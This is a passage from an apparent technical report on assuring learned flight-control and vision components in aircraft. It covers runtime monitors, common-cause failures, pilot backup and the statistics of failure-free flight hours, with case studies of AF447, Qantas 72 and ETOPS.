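A safeguard for the runway camera needs some sign that the camera system's output is wrong. It cannot rely on the aircraft's movements alone, because a smooth, stable descent towards a taxiway looks like a normal approach. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) have the network estimate its own uncertainty and then check its output against the known shape of the runway (*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*).

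For each coordinate of the runway's four corners, the network gives a position in the image and a standard deviation σ, which is a measure of how far off that position may be. Ordinary software finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the corners. It then calculates where the corners should appear from that position and compares them with the network's answer. In simplified form, the test adds up the remaining differences rᵢ, each divided by its uncertainty:

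s = Σ (rᵢ / σᵢ)²

Four corners give eight coordinates. The aircraft's position and orientation take up six of them, which leaves two for the check. If the network's uncertainties are right, the probability that a sound answer exceeds a threshold c is:

P(s > c) = e^(−c/2)

A threshold of 13.8 would reject one sound answer in a thousand. At ten images per second, a one-minute approach yields 600 images and therefore an average of 0.6 false alarms. Reducing that to one false alarm per thousand approaches would require raising the threshold to 26.6, which would let larger errors pass.

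The researchers tried the check on 1,261 validation images. For the network's normal answers, the results closely matched the theory. They then imitated a mistake they had seen the network make, in which it placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The check clearly separated these cases from the normal ones. This is good evidence that the check can detect one kind of error, in which the network gets some runway corners right and others badly wrong.

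The check can miss an error that affects all the corners consistently. If the network marked a parallel runway of the same size, 150 metres to one side, the corners would perfectly fit a possible aircraft position 150 metres from the true one. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check gets worse as the errors become more correlated, and fails completely when they are perfectly correlated.

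The check also depends on the network's estimates of its own uncertainty, which may be far too small on unfamiliar images. Estimates that are too large can hide errors. Doubling every σ divides s by four, so an error that scored 40 would score 10 and pass even the lower threshold. Comparing the camera-based position estimate with satellite navigation would avoid both weaknesses, unless something disturbed the satellite signal at the same time.

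### When both fail together

Suppose a learned component fails dangerously once in 10,000 flight hours and its monitor misses one failure in 100,000. If the two are independent, the combined rate is:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

This just meets the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. Now suppose that a share β of the component's failures also defeats the monitor. With p for the component's failure rate and m for the share of other failures that the monitor misses, the combined rate is:

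P = p × [β + (1 − β) × m]

| Share of failures that defeat both | Combined rate per flight hour |
| --- | --- |
| None | 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.001% | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.1% | About 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | About 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | About 10⁻⁵ |

If 1% of failures defeat both the learned component and the monitor, the combined failure rate is a thousand times higher than it would be if they failed independently. Improving how well the monitor catches the other failures hardly helps. Even if it missed only one in ten million of them, the combined rate would still be about 10⁻⁶.

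One per cent may be optimistic when the component and the monitor use the same camera, because fog can make both fail. An error in the stored position of the runway could also mislead two otherwise separate systems. Engineers can reduce the overlap by using different sensors, data and methods, but the remaining overlap is very hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than one in 100,000 of the component's failures, it would have to catch about 300,000 in a row. At one failure per 10,000 hours, collecting that many would take three billion flight hours, as long as testing the whole system directly. Engineers can create failures much faster in a simulator, but only the kinds they have thought of.

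The backup has to be reliable too. If it fails once in every thousand times it takes over, the combined failure rate is at least 10⁻⁷, however good the monitor is. A backup that rarely acts may also have a fault that nobody discovers until the backup is needed, so operators have to test it regularly.

### False alarms at a bad moment

A safeguard that can take control can also cause an accident. MCAS, which was conventional software, did so when it acted on false sensor readings. A safeguard on a learned controller may likewise respond to a false alarm by replacing a correct command with a dangerous one.

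The harm depends on when the alarm occurs. An unnecessary climb at cruising altitude is mostly a nuisance, but a hard pull-up at low speed just above the runway could stall the aircraft. Suppose false alarms occur once in 10,000 hours and there are ten seconds in a two-hour flight when the backup manoeuvre would be catastrophic. If alarms are equally likely at any time, the rate of such accidents is:

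10⁻⁴ × 10 / 7,200 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

That is 140 times the allowed rate. The true rate could be higher because aircraft fly closest to their limits near the ground, where a small sensor error is more likely to trigger an alarm.

Designers can require two monitors to agree before the backup takes over. If each monitor independently misses one failure in a thousand, the pair will miss about two in a thousand but raise far fewer false alarms than one monitor would. If either monitor can trigger the backup, the pair will miss only one failure in a million but raise twice as many false alarms as one monitor would. Neither rule is best throughout a flight, so designers may want different rules, or different backups, for different phases.

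Auto GCAS reduces false alarms by acting late. According to Air Combat Command, it should activate only when needed to prevent a ground collision. A pilot flying low on purpose is therefore less likely to lose control to the system, but the aircraft has less height left for the recovery. Blending the commands makes the handover smoother, but if the safeguard has a wrong altitude reading, λ can still rise to 1 and give the backup full control.

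### The pilot as the safeguard

Designers have long counted on pilots to catch automation's errors. Certification allows this if the pilot can respond in time, and Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly to MCAS within four seconds. Designers can hardly count on a response that fast from a pilot who has supervised reliable automation for hours, or who, as in EASA's Level 3A, steps in only when alerted.

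Air France flight 447 shows how badly a handover from automation to pilots can go, although its Airbus A330 had no learned component. On 1 June 2009, the aircraft was cruising at night over the Atlantic when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. French investigators found that the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, and that the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

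The crew had a safe alternative at first. The aircraft could fly normally, the speed readings were wrong for less than a minute, and holding a normal pitch and engine power would have kept the aircraft flying. But the ice that disconnected the autopilot also removed the speed readings the pilots needed to understand the situation. The stall warning added to the confusion. It stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computers to treat as valid and returned when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to cause the warning.

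When the emergency began, two pilots were at the controls and the captain was resting. The captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half later. Manufacturers have since proposed leaving one pilot alone at the controls during the cruise while the other sleeps. EASA calls this extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs) and commissioned a study of whether it could be as safe as flying with two pilots. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) presents the results.

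The researchers compared one pilot with two in each task and emergency of a flight. They drew on earlier research, interviews with manufacturers, a survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. They tested crews in an A320 simulator for fatigue, boredom and grogginess after waking. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) assessed crews' workload, awareness of the situation and decisions in an A350 simulator, both in normal flight and during system failures. The procedure allowed 150 minutes for a pilot to leave the cockpit, rest and be ready for duty again.

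A lone pilot may not be alert enough to detect danger. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. A second pilot would normally notice if a colleague became ill or confused. In an older simulation of subtle incapacitation, noticing took 30 seconds to four minutes, and 90 seconds on average. The study found no instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation. If cabin crew checked on the pilot every 15 minutes, the average delay would be seven and a half minutes, even if they noticed the problem at every visit. Many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

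A sleeping pilot is a slow backup because grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. An airliner at 480 knots covers 280 nautical miles in that time. In a simulator experiment, crews handled an engine fire equally well after an interrupted rest, but the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started. The experiment also had few participants, so it was a weak test of waking up in an emergency.

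A single event can also disable both pilots. After a rapid loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people can typically act for only 15 to 30 seconds. The sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what had happened and put on an oxygen mask within that time. The study assumes that the aircraft would begin an emergency descent automatically, so the protection would again depend partly on automation.

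A second pilot also catches poor decisions. In the A350 simulator, a lone pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose an unsuitable airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot returned. The researchers thought software could cross-check some predictable tasks but not every decision.

The researchers concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that extended minimum-crew operations are as safe as flying with two pilots. Manufacturers had not shared details of their planned systems, so the researchers could not assess how well those systems would compensate for the missing pilot. They did not measure an accident rate or show that single-pilot cruise could never be safe enough. According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025), EASA wants more research and new technology before it recommends going further.

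### What changes as authority widens

The three premises become harder to meet as a learned system gains control of more of the aircraft, as these examples show:

| System | Danger to detect | Safe alternative | Possible common failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yaw damper | Unwanted rudder movement | Switch it off | Shared electrical power |
| Learned landing controller | A path that misses the runway | Climb away and try again | Fog, or a wrong runway position in the database |
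| Automation that replaces the crew | Unsafe movements and bad decisions | Another system that can fly and land the aircraft | Shared sensors and data, or a situation that no designer foresaw |

Giving a learned system broad control changes the backup more than the other safeguards. A yaw damper needs almost no backup, because the aircraft can fly without it. But if a system that has replaced the crew fails over the ocean, switching it off leaves nobody flying. Its backup has to fly the aircraft for hours, reach an airport and land, so it also needs broad authority. An emergency landing system is a possible starting point, since it can do most of this with conventional software. But its designers would have to allow for faults in the aircraft, because an engine fire or failed sensors might have caused the main system to fail.

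Hobbs and colleagues defend simple monitors by arguing that a safeguard does not get harder to check as the controller becomes more complex, because the safeguard only has to keep the aircraft within its limits. Auto GCAS could command the same pull-up whether an unconscious pilot or a neural network had put the aircraft into a dive. Engineers would not have to verify the safeguard again after each change to the network. This is a strong argument for limits on height, speed, g-force and distance from other aircraft, and it is the best reason to think that broad learned automation could be certified at all.

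The controller's quality still matters, and Hobbs and colleagues say that a safeguard cannot replace all confidence in the controller. If the controller failed once in 100 hours instead of once in 10,000, the combined failure rate with the same monitor would be 10⁻⁷ per hour, assuming independent failures, which is a hundred times the limit. The safeguard's verification also holds only while the aircraft and the backup behave as the engineers assumed. If a new version of the controller can retract the flaps or shut down an engine, the same backup may no longer be able to recover the aircraft.

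Bad decisions are harder for a monitor to catch than bad movements. For example, the automation might pass one suitable airport after another while fuel runs low. The aircraft's height, speed and attitude would stay normal, so a monitor that checks only those would not intervene until it was too late. The designers could require the aircraft always to have enough fuel to reach an open airport, but the monitor would then need forecasts, runway closures and an estimate of the fuel needed for each route. It would be doing much of the flight planning itself, possibly with the same data as the system it checks.

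Adding a separate monitor for each danger keeps each one simple, but the monitors may give conflicting instructions, as collision avoidance and terrain warning systems can. F3269 requires a clear rule for choosing between conflicting instructions, but the designer decides what the rule is. Nagarajan and colleagues list this choice among the problems that need more research.

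## What failure-free flight hours can prove

If a learned system has flown for years without a dangerous failure, its manufacturer can use that record as evidence, along with tests, proofs and safeguards. How much the record proves depends mainly on how many hours it covers, and even a very long record falls far short of showing a dangerous failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour.

### The zero-failure bound

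A frozen model can have a failure rate because, as Pai argues, its inputs vary. If it processes K inputs per hour, and each has the same small probability p of causing a failure, the failure rate is λ = K·p per hour. The probability of flying t hours without a failure is then very nearly:

P(no failure in t hours) = e^(−λt)

The higher the failure rate, the less likely a long clean record becomes. Engineers can therefore look for the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

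e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / t ≈ 3/t

After t flight hours without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/t per hour. A thousand failure-free hours therefore give a limit of 0.003 per hour, or one failure in 333 hours. The 99% limit is 4.6/t. If one failure occurs in the t hours, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/t.

The limit is an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A perfect system would always produce a clean record, but a system that fails at half the limit would also produce one 22% of the time. A system's true rate must be far below the limit for it to pass such a test reliably. If the rate is exactly 3/t, the system has only a 5% chance of reaching t hours without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it needs a rate about 58 times lower.

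### What the bound assumes

The formula requires a constant failure rate. For a fleet, a constant average over all aircraft, routes and seasons is enough. If new runway lighting raised the camera's failure rate, ten previous years without a failure would prove little about the next year.

The software must also stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fix can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in the fix is to run the new version for a long time. A manufacturer that retrained its network every month would restart the count each time. If the fleet flew 250,000 hours between updates, no version could support a limit below 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour unless hours flown with earlier versions also counted. A model that keeps learning in service has no fixed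 version on which to accumulate hours.

The pattern of use must not change either. Suppose the runway camera's network fails on one snowy landing in 10,000 and almost never otherwise. An airline that lands in snow once in every 1,000 landings would have a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per landing. With the same network, an airline that lands in snow once in every five landings would have a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is 200 times higher.

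Flight hours are also the wrong unit for a system that rarely acts. If a fleet carries an emergency landing system for three million hours without a false activation, the rate of false activations is probably below 10⁻⁶ per hour. But if the system made only ten landings in those hours, all successful, its chance of failing on any given landing could still be as high as 26%.

Finally, the 3/t limit holds only if every failure is noticed and reported. If pilots correct the system's dangerous errors and report only one in ten, the limit rises to 30/t. A crash will be noticed, but a record without crashes depends on both the system and the pilots who supervise it.

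### A fleet of 1,000 aircraft

The hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft used earlier to illustrate the 10⁻⁹ limit flies three million hours a year. The table shows how long the fleet must fly without a failure to support each certification limit with 95% confidence.

| Limit per flight hour | Clean hours needed | Time for the fleet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁵ (major) | 300,000 | About five weeks |
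| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 30 million | 10 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

If the fleet retired after 30 years without a catastrophic failure, its 90 million flight hours would support an upper limit of 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour on the failure rate, still 33 times too high. Even if the system had been good enough, those hours would be too few to prove it.

The authority also has to decide before most of these hours have been flown. A test programme of 3,000 hours supports a limit of only 10⁻³ per hour. If the authority approved the system on that basis and the true rate of catastrophic failures were 10⁻⁶ per hour, the fleet would be expected to have three accidents per year. Those accidents would reveal the problem fairly quickly, but testing would not have prevented them.

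### Why more testing does not close the gap

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined whether testing before service could do better. Their paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. Such a system would fail on average once in ten billion hours. With 10,000 copies running day and night, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. With ten copies, about the most they thought budgets would usually allow, it would take 114,000 years.

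Developers normally fix faults as they find them, so Butler and Finelli also looked at models that predict a program's reliability from its history of fixes. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes. But at ten inputs per second, finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the estimated time to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

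Testing time grows so fast because testing tends to reveal the frequent faults first, leaving the rare ones. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, a command and control system, testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each appeared only about once in 5,000 years of running. Retraining a network fits the models even less well than fixing a program does, because it may change answers the network used to get right.

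Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

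More reliable versions would make this problem harder to detect. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would most likely not reveal it. Butler and Finelli saw two unattractive options: accept a less demanding requirement, or give up trying to demonstrate the figure by experiment.

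### An even chance of the same again

Littlewood and Strigini asked the more practical question of how likely a system is to get through the next t hours without failure after t₀ failure-free hours. They used Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior (how likely each failure rate seemed before the flights) and updates it with the flight record.

To represent an observer with no prior knowledge, they gave every failure rate the same weight. A clean record multiplies the weight of each rate λ by e^(−λt₀), the chance that a system with that rate would have produced the record. Averaging the chance of further survival over the new weights gives:

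P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A fleet with one failure-free year would have only an even chance of another, and it would need a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of a billion more. The same weights also give a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/t₀, so this result agrees with the zero-failure bound.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that their prior is unrealistic, since nobody thinks one failure per second is as likely as one per century. A common alternative prior gives more weight to low failure rates and raises the 50% chance to 71%. Such changes to the prior make little difference when the record is a million times too short.

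A modest test can leave an observer highly confident in a system only if the observer's prior belief in it was already strong. In one of the paper's examples, the observer has seen a system run for 1,000 hours without failure and wants to be 50% confident that it will run for a million. A suitable prior would already have to put that confidence at 46%, so the 1,000 hours add only four percentage points.

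### Starting from 90% confidence

Strigini, Povyakalo, Bishop, Zhao and others have turned this point into a method called conservative Bayesian inference. Engineers state only the beliefs they can defend, which usually leaves many priors possible. They then calculate with the prior that gives the most pessimistic answer, as *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) explains.

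Suppose engineers are 90% confident, before any flying, that a system has no dangerous faults. They claim to know nothing about the failure rate if it does have one. Let x = e^(−λt) be the chance that a faulty system gets through t hours without failing. Then:

P(t clean hours) = 0.9 + 0.1x

P(2t clean hours) = 0.9 + 0.1x²

P(failure in the next t hours, after t clean hours) = 0.1x(1 − x) / (0.9 + 0.1x)

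The chance of failure in the next period is highest, at 2.6%, when x = √90 − 9 ≈ 0.487. If x is close to 0, the fault would almost certainly have caused a failure already, and if x is close to 1, it causes failures so rarely that it will probably not cause one in the next period either. Spreading the remaining 10% over several failure rates cannot raise the chance above 2.6%, because the result is a weighted average of the chances for each rate alone.

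The same calculation works for longer and shorter periods:

| Length of the next period | Chance of failure with no prior knowledge | Worst-case chance with 90% prior confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One tenth of the clean record | 9% | 0.4% |
| Equal to the clean record | 50% | 2.6% |
| Ten times the clean record | 91% | 7.3% |

For the fleet of 1,000 aircraft, a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would mean a 0.3% chance of a catastrophic failure each year. After one failure-free year, the worst-case chance for the second year is 2.6%, about nine times the 0.3% target. After ten failure-free years, the worst-case chance for the eleventh is 0.4%, close to the target. Without prior confidence, the fleet would need 1,000 failure-free years to support a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

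However, if the 90% was justified, ten failure-free years show that a failure in the next year is unlikely, but not that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that no single prior is the worst case for every question. For example, the failure rate that gives the worst case for a future period as long as the failure-free one gives only a 5.1% chance of failure over a period ten times as long, when the true worst case is 7.3%. An engineer who reused that rate would underestimate the risk while believing the estimate was cautious. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive worst cases for systems whose failures are counted per use rather than per hour, which would suit landings better.

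The method also suggests how to introduce a new system. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work by Bishop and colleagues on "confidence bootstrapping", which starts with a small deployment and uses each failure-free period to support a larger one. If each stage doubled the total hours, ten stages would take an aircraft system from 3,000 test hours to about three million. The worst-case chance of failure would be 2.6% in each stage and at most 10% over all ten. A frequent fault would probably appear while few aircraft carried the system, though expanding in stages does not make the system itself safer.

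### What could justify the 90%

Nothing could justify 90% confidence that the runway camera's network by itself is free of faults, because engineers already know that it gets some test pictures wrong. The 90% would have to apply to the whole system, as confidence that no mistake by the network can lead to a dangerous failure.

*Safe AI* (2022) separates the parts of a system similarly, treating the part that interprets sensor data as possibly faulty and assuming that everything else may be perfect. It proposes estimating the probability of a fault from the network's uncertainty or the quality of the assurance work. For the camera that probability is practically one, so the argument has to rest on the monitor and the backup. Developers can build both by conventional methods, but they would still need to be 90% confident that no common cause, such as fog or a wrong runway position, can ever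 defeat the safeguards.

A developer's track record might justify the figure. If a method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will succeed at:

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Eight successes in a row give exactly 90%. But a success here is a system with no dangerous faults, and finding that out takes an enormous amount of flying for each of the eight. The systems would also have to be similar, and software has no accepted measure of similarity. Developers of learned flight control have no such series, so n = 0 and the formula gives 50%. The worst-case chance of failure over another period of the same length then rises from 2.6% to 17%.

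A complete check is the most convincing basis for confidence that a system contains no error. A Safety Net matches its collision-avoidance table at every grid point, so 90% confidence that the network contains no error seems modest. Confidence that the table's advice is always safe would need separate support.

In their 2011 retrospective on their paper, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini argue that good development practice is evidence that software may have no faults at all, not evidence for any particular failure rate. This supports the form of the calculation. But they also complain that nobody collects data on how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false. Without such data, the 90% is a judgement, and the accuracy of the calculation depends on it.

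### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet when its flight control computers suddenly pushed the nose down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. The fault was in conventional software that processed angle-of-attack readings, including those used for envelope protection, and the aircraft had no learned component.

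According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's (ATSB) investigation report, one of the three units that supply air data began sending false values, or spikes. The software normally averaged the readings from two of the units. When one of them deviated too far, the software used a stored value for 1.2 seconds and then accepted whatever readings came next. A second spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended. The software averaged a false reading of 50.6 degrees with a correct one of 2.3 to get an angle of about 26 degrees, and commanded the dive. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' sidesticks had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

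The fault had been in the software since the aircraft entered service. A test flight in December 1991 had revealed a problem with an earlier version, and the redesign that fixed it introduced the new fault. Reviews, safety assessments, simulations and further tests all failed to detect the new fault. Littlewood and Strigini described this danger in 1993, that fixing one fault can introduce another.

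The ATSB reports that this was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. The total may include some flying after the accident, but if nearly all of it came before, the fleet had a clean record of about 28 million hours. By the zero-failure bound, that supported a limit of:

3 / 28,000,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

The accident is consistent with this limit. It contradicts only the stronger conclusion that 28 million failure-free flight hours had shown that the software had no dangerous faults.

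The ATSB divided one event by 28 million hours to get a rate of less than 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. It classed the accident as hazardous and found the rate acceptable for that class, whose limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour. The rate is a reasonable best estimate, but with one failure in t hours, the 95% upper confidence bound is 4.7/t, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The record is therefore compatible with the requirement but does not demonstrate it with 95% confidence.

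The accident also tests the bound's assumptions. The software could fail only when another unit had a rare fault, which occurred just three times in 128 million hours of unit operation. Two of the three cases involved the same unit, and the ATSB thought only a few units were likely to be susceptible. The risk was therefore higher on some aircraft than on others, and a supplier could have raised the failure rate for the whole fleet by delivering more susceptible units, even if the flight control software stayed the same. In 2006, the unit that later failed on flight 72 sent false readings for half an hour on the same aircraft. The software did not fail then, so those hours counted as failure-free.

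Limited authority kept the accident from being worse. One of the two functions behind the dive did not work at low speed, and below 500 feet the other had a delay too long for these spikes to trigger it. In simulations just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet of height. If the same flaw could have pushed the nose down just above the runway, the failure condition might have been catastrophic. The 28 million failure-free hours would still have supported an upper limit of about 10⁻⁷ on the failure rate, which is a hundred times too high for a catastrophic failure condition.

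### What simulated hours add

A simulator can supply hours that a fleet cannot. If 1,000 computers each ran simulated flights at 100 times real speed, they would log three billion hours in under three and a half years. If no failures occurred, the zero-failure bound would support a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour, but only in the simulated world.

Butler and Finelli were sceptical of speeding up tests, because flight controls process ten or more inputs per second and each test takes time to run and check. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but argued that the main doubts now concerned the equipment that runs the tests and the program that decides whether each result is correct.

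The true failure rate has two parts:

λ = λ(situations the simulator can produce) + λ(situations it cannot)

Simulated hours can limit only the first part. Suppose a system has flown three billion simulated hours and three million real ones without a failure. The simulated hours support a limit of 10⁻⁹ for the first part, but only real flying tests the second, and three million real hours support a limit no lower than 10⁻⁶. Real flying alone would give the same limit for both parts together, so the simulated hours lower the overall figure only if engineers can show that the simulator leaves out almost nothing dangerous.

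Engineers can express their trust in the simulator as a probability and use it as the prior in a conservative Bayesian calculation. If they were 90% confident that the simulator was complete and realistic, three billion simulated hours without a failure would make them roughly 90% confident that the failure rate was no higher than 10⁻⁹. After the fleet had flown for a year without a failure, the worst-case chance of a failure in the second year would be about 2.9%, the sum of the earlier 2.6% and the 0.3% from a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. Simulation can therefore help to justify the starting confidence, but only if engineers can justify their trust in the simulator.

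Simulated flights must also include each condition in realistic proportion, unless engineers correct for the difference. Engineers can save time by simulating rare conditions more often than they occur. If one landing in 100 takes place in fog, a million simulated landings in fog test that condition as thoroughly as 100 million landings in the usual mix of weather. This works only if engineers know the true share of landings in fog and the simulated fog looks like real fog in the camera images.

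A good simulator may still not reveal a fault if nobody thinks of the right test. Airbus had a simulation of the complete flight control system that accepted several hundred kinds of input, including false sensor values. After the accident, its engineers reproduced the dive with a simulation tool from the aircraft's development. The ATSB concluded that before the accident they would not realistically have tried two spikes 1.2 seconds apart unless someone had already suspected a problem.

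Broad automation also makes the results harder to judge. Testers can measure how far from the centreline a simulated landing was, but they have no agreed answer for where an aircraft with a sick passenger should have diverted. If they count only crashes as failures, the system could make poor decisions in thousands of simulated flights and still have no recorded failures.

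## Service experience: when past flying counts for the next approval

Service experience is the record of a system in real operation, offered as evidence for approval. It avoids the doubts about simulators, but it comes from a particular version of the system, flown on particular aircraft for a particular purpose. A manufacturer that wants it to count towards a new approval has to show that the past flying resembles the future flying.

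### What has to stay the same

DO-178C lets applicants use service experience to meet some of its objectives, provided the authority agrees. The previous edition, DO-178B, defined it as an unbroken period in which the software runs in a known environment and someone records its successive failures. Because the period must be unbroken, a manufacturer can't leave out a bad month. *Software Service History Handbook* (Ferrell and Ferrell, 2002), written for the FAA, turned the definition into a list of questions for applicants. *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience* (Mutuel, Bayle and Aime, 2016) set out DO-178C's conditions one by one. The table groups the main conditions and shows how the runway camera could fail to meet each.

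| What must match | What the applicant has to show | How the runway camera could break the condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product | Someone tracked every version and analysed every change | The manufacturer retrained the network halfway through the period |
| Environment | The computer, connected equipment and inputs are the same or similar | The new aircraft carries the camera in a different place |
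| Use | The software does the same job in the same operating modes | The network used to draw a box on a display and now steers |
| Reporting | Failure reports are complete and linked to versions | Pilots got used to wrong boxes and stopped reporting them |

Under DO-178C, the software must also have received the relevant combinations of inputs during the service period, and any code that was inactive then must stay inactive in the new use. Five years of daytime landings would therefore not count toward approving the camera for night landings. These conditions can rule out much of a service record. In an example from Ferrell and Ferrell, 10,000 copies of a program are in use, but only ten do work similar to the proposed use.

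Problem reporting is often the weakest part of a service history. Users who find a way around a problem may stop reporting it, and some vendors log only the first occurrence. If only some users install a correction, the service history covers two versions of the software. Ferrell and Ferrell also consider total flight time a poor measure for software that works only during landing. If landing takes three minutes of a two-hour flight, a million flight hours include only 25,000 hours of use.

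Even a good service record replaces only part of the usual evidence. About 60% of DO-178B's objectives concern verification, and Ferrell and Ferrell compare years of use to several kinds of testing. But years of use provide no direct evidence of how the developers planned the work or wrote the requirements, and they rarely exercise error-handling code, which crews depend on most when something else has already gone wrong.

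### How many hours would be enough

DO-178C sets no minimum number of hours of service experience. The amount needed depends on the software's assurance level, the differences between the old and new environments, and the other evidence available. ED-153, the European guidelines for air traffic control software, requires a year without failure (8,760 hours) for the second-highest assurance level and half a year for the third. It does not allow this kind of evidence for the highest level. By the zero-failure bound, a failure-free year on one installation supports an upper limit of about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour.

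Mutuel and colleagues proposed minimums for aircraft, which are not FAA policy: a million flight hours for level A, 10,000 for level B, 100 for level C and one for level D. The formula behind them is:

minimum hours = C / P

P is the allowed probability of the failure condition per hour. C is the reused part's contribution to that condition, roughly the share of its failures that would cause it. The figures fit a C of 0.001, so they suit a part whose failures are nearly always harmless. For a controller that could crash the aircraft whenever it failed, C would be close to 1 and the minimum for level A would be a billion hours.

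A million hours is too few even with the lower value of C. That value allows the part one failure per million hours, but a million hours without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the rate is no higher than three per million hours. Mutuel and colleagues acknowledge that applicants would find C difficult to justify. They reported in 2016 that certification projects were not considering software service history and were considering hardware experience only at level D.

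### Twin-engine flights far from an airport

Accumulated hours have counted for much more in approving long flights by twin-engine aircraft. U.S. airlines may not normally fly a twin more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport, measured at its one-engine cruising speed. Flights approved to go farther are called extended operations, or ETOPS. According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the first exceptions, in 1977, allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean. The FAA raised the maximum to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988.

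The approval depends largely on how often engines shut down in flight. The design requirements in the FAA's *Appendix K* normally require at least 250,000 engine-hours of service across the world fleet with the same combination of aircraft and engine. Hours with the same engine on another aircraft may justify a lower minimum, but a significant part of the total must still come from the candidate aircraft.

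The first two columns below give the FAA's limits. The others are calculated from them, assuming that the engines fail independently and using four hours as an example of a longer diversion.

| Longest diversion | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours at that rate | Chance that the second engine stops during the diversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 12.5 | 1 in 10,000 |
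| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 5 | About 1 in 17,000 |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | 2.5 | 1 in 25,000 (four hours) |

A manufacturer whose engines only meet the 120-minute rate must also list corrective actions that would bring it down to 0.02.

Engineers can count these failures because they happen often enough to measure and seldom cause an accident. After one engine stops, the crew flies to an airport on the other. The accident that ETOPS is mainly meant to prevent needs a second shutdown before landing. At the 180-minute limit, each engine stops at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, so the rate at which one engine stops and the other follows within three hours is:

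2 × (2 × 10⁻⁵) × (3 × 2 × 10⁻⁵) = 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

This comes close to the limit for a catastrophic failure condition without requiring a billion hours of observation. The calculation is invalid if one cause stops both engines. The FAA's rule therefore also covers fuel exhaustion and limits maintenance on both engines at the same time, because a mechanic could make the same mistake on both.

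A learned controller with a monitor has a similar structure to a twin-engine aircraft, and engineers could count the monitor's interventions as they count engine shutdowns. But both engines have the same kind of failure, and engineers can measure its rate directly from fleet data. Those data would include too few of the monitor's misses to estimate how often they occur.

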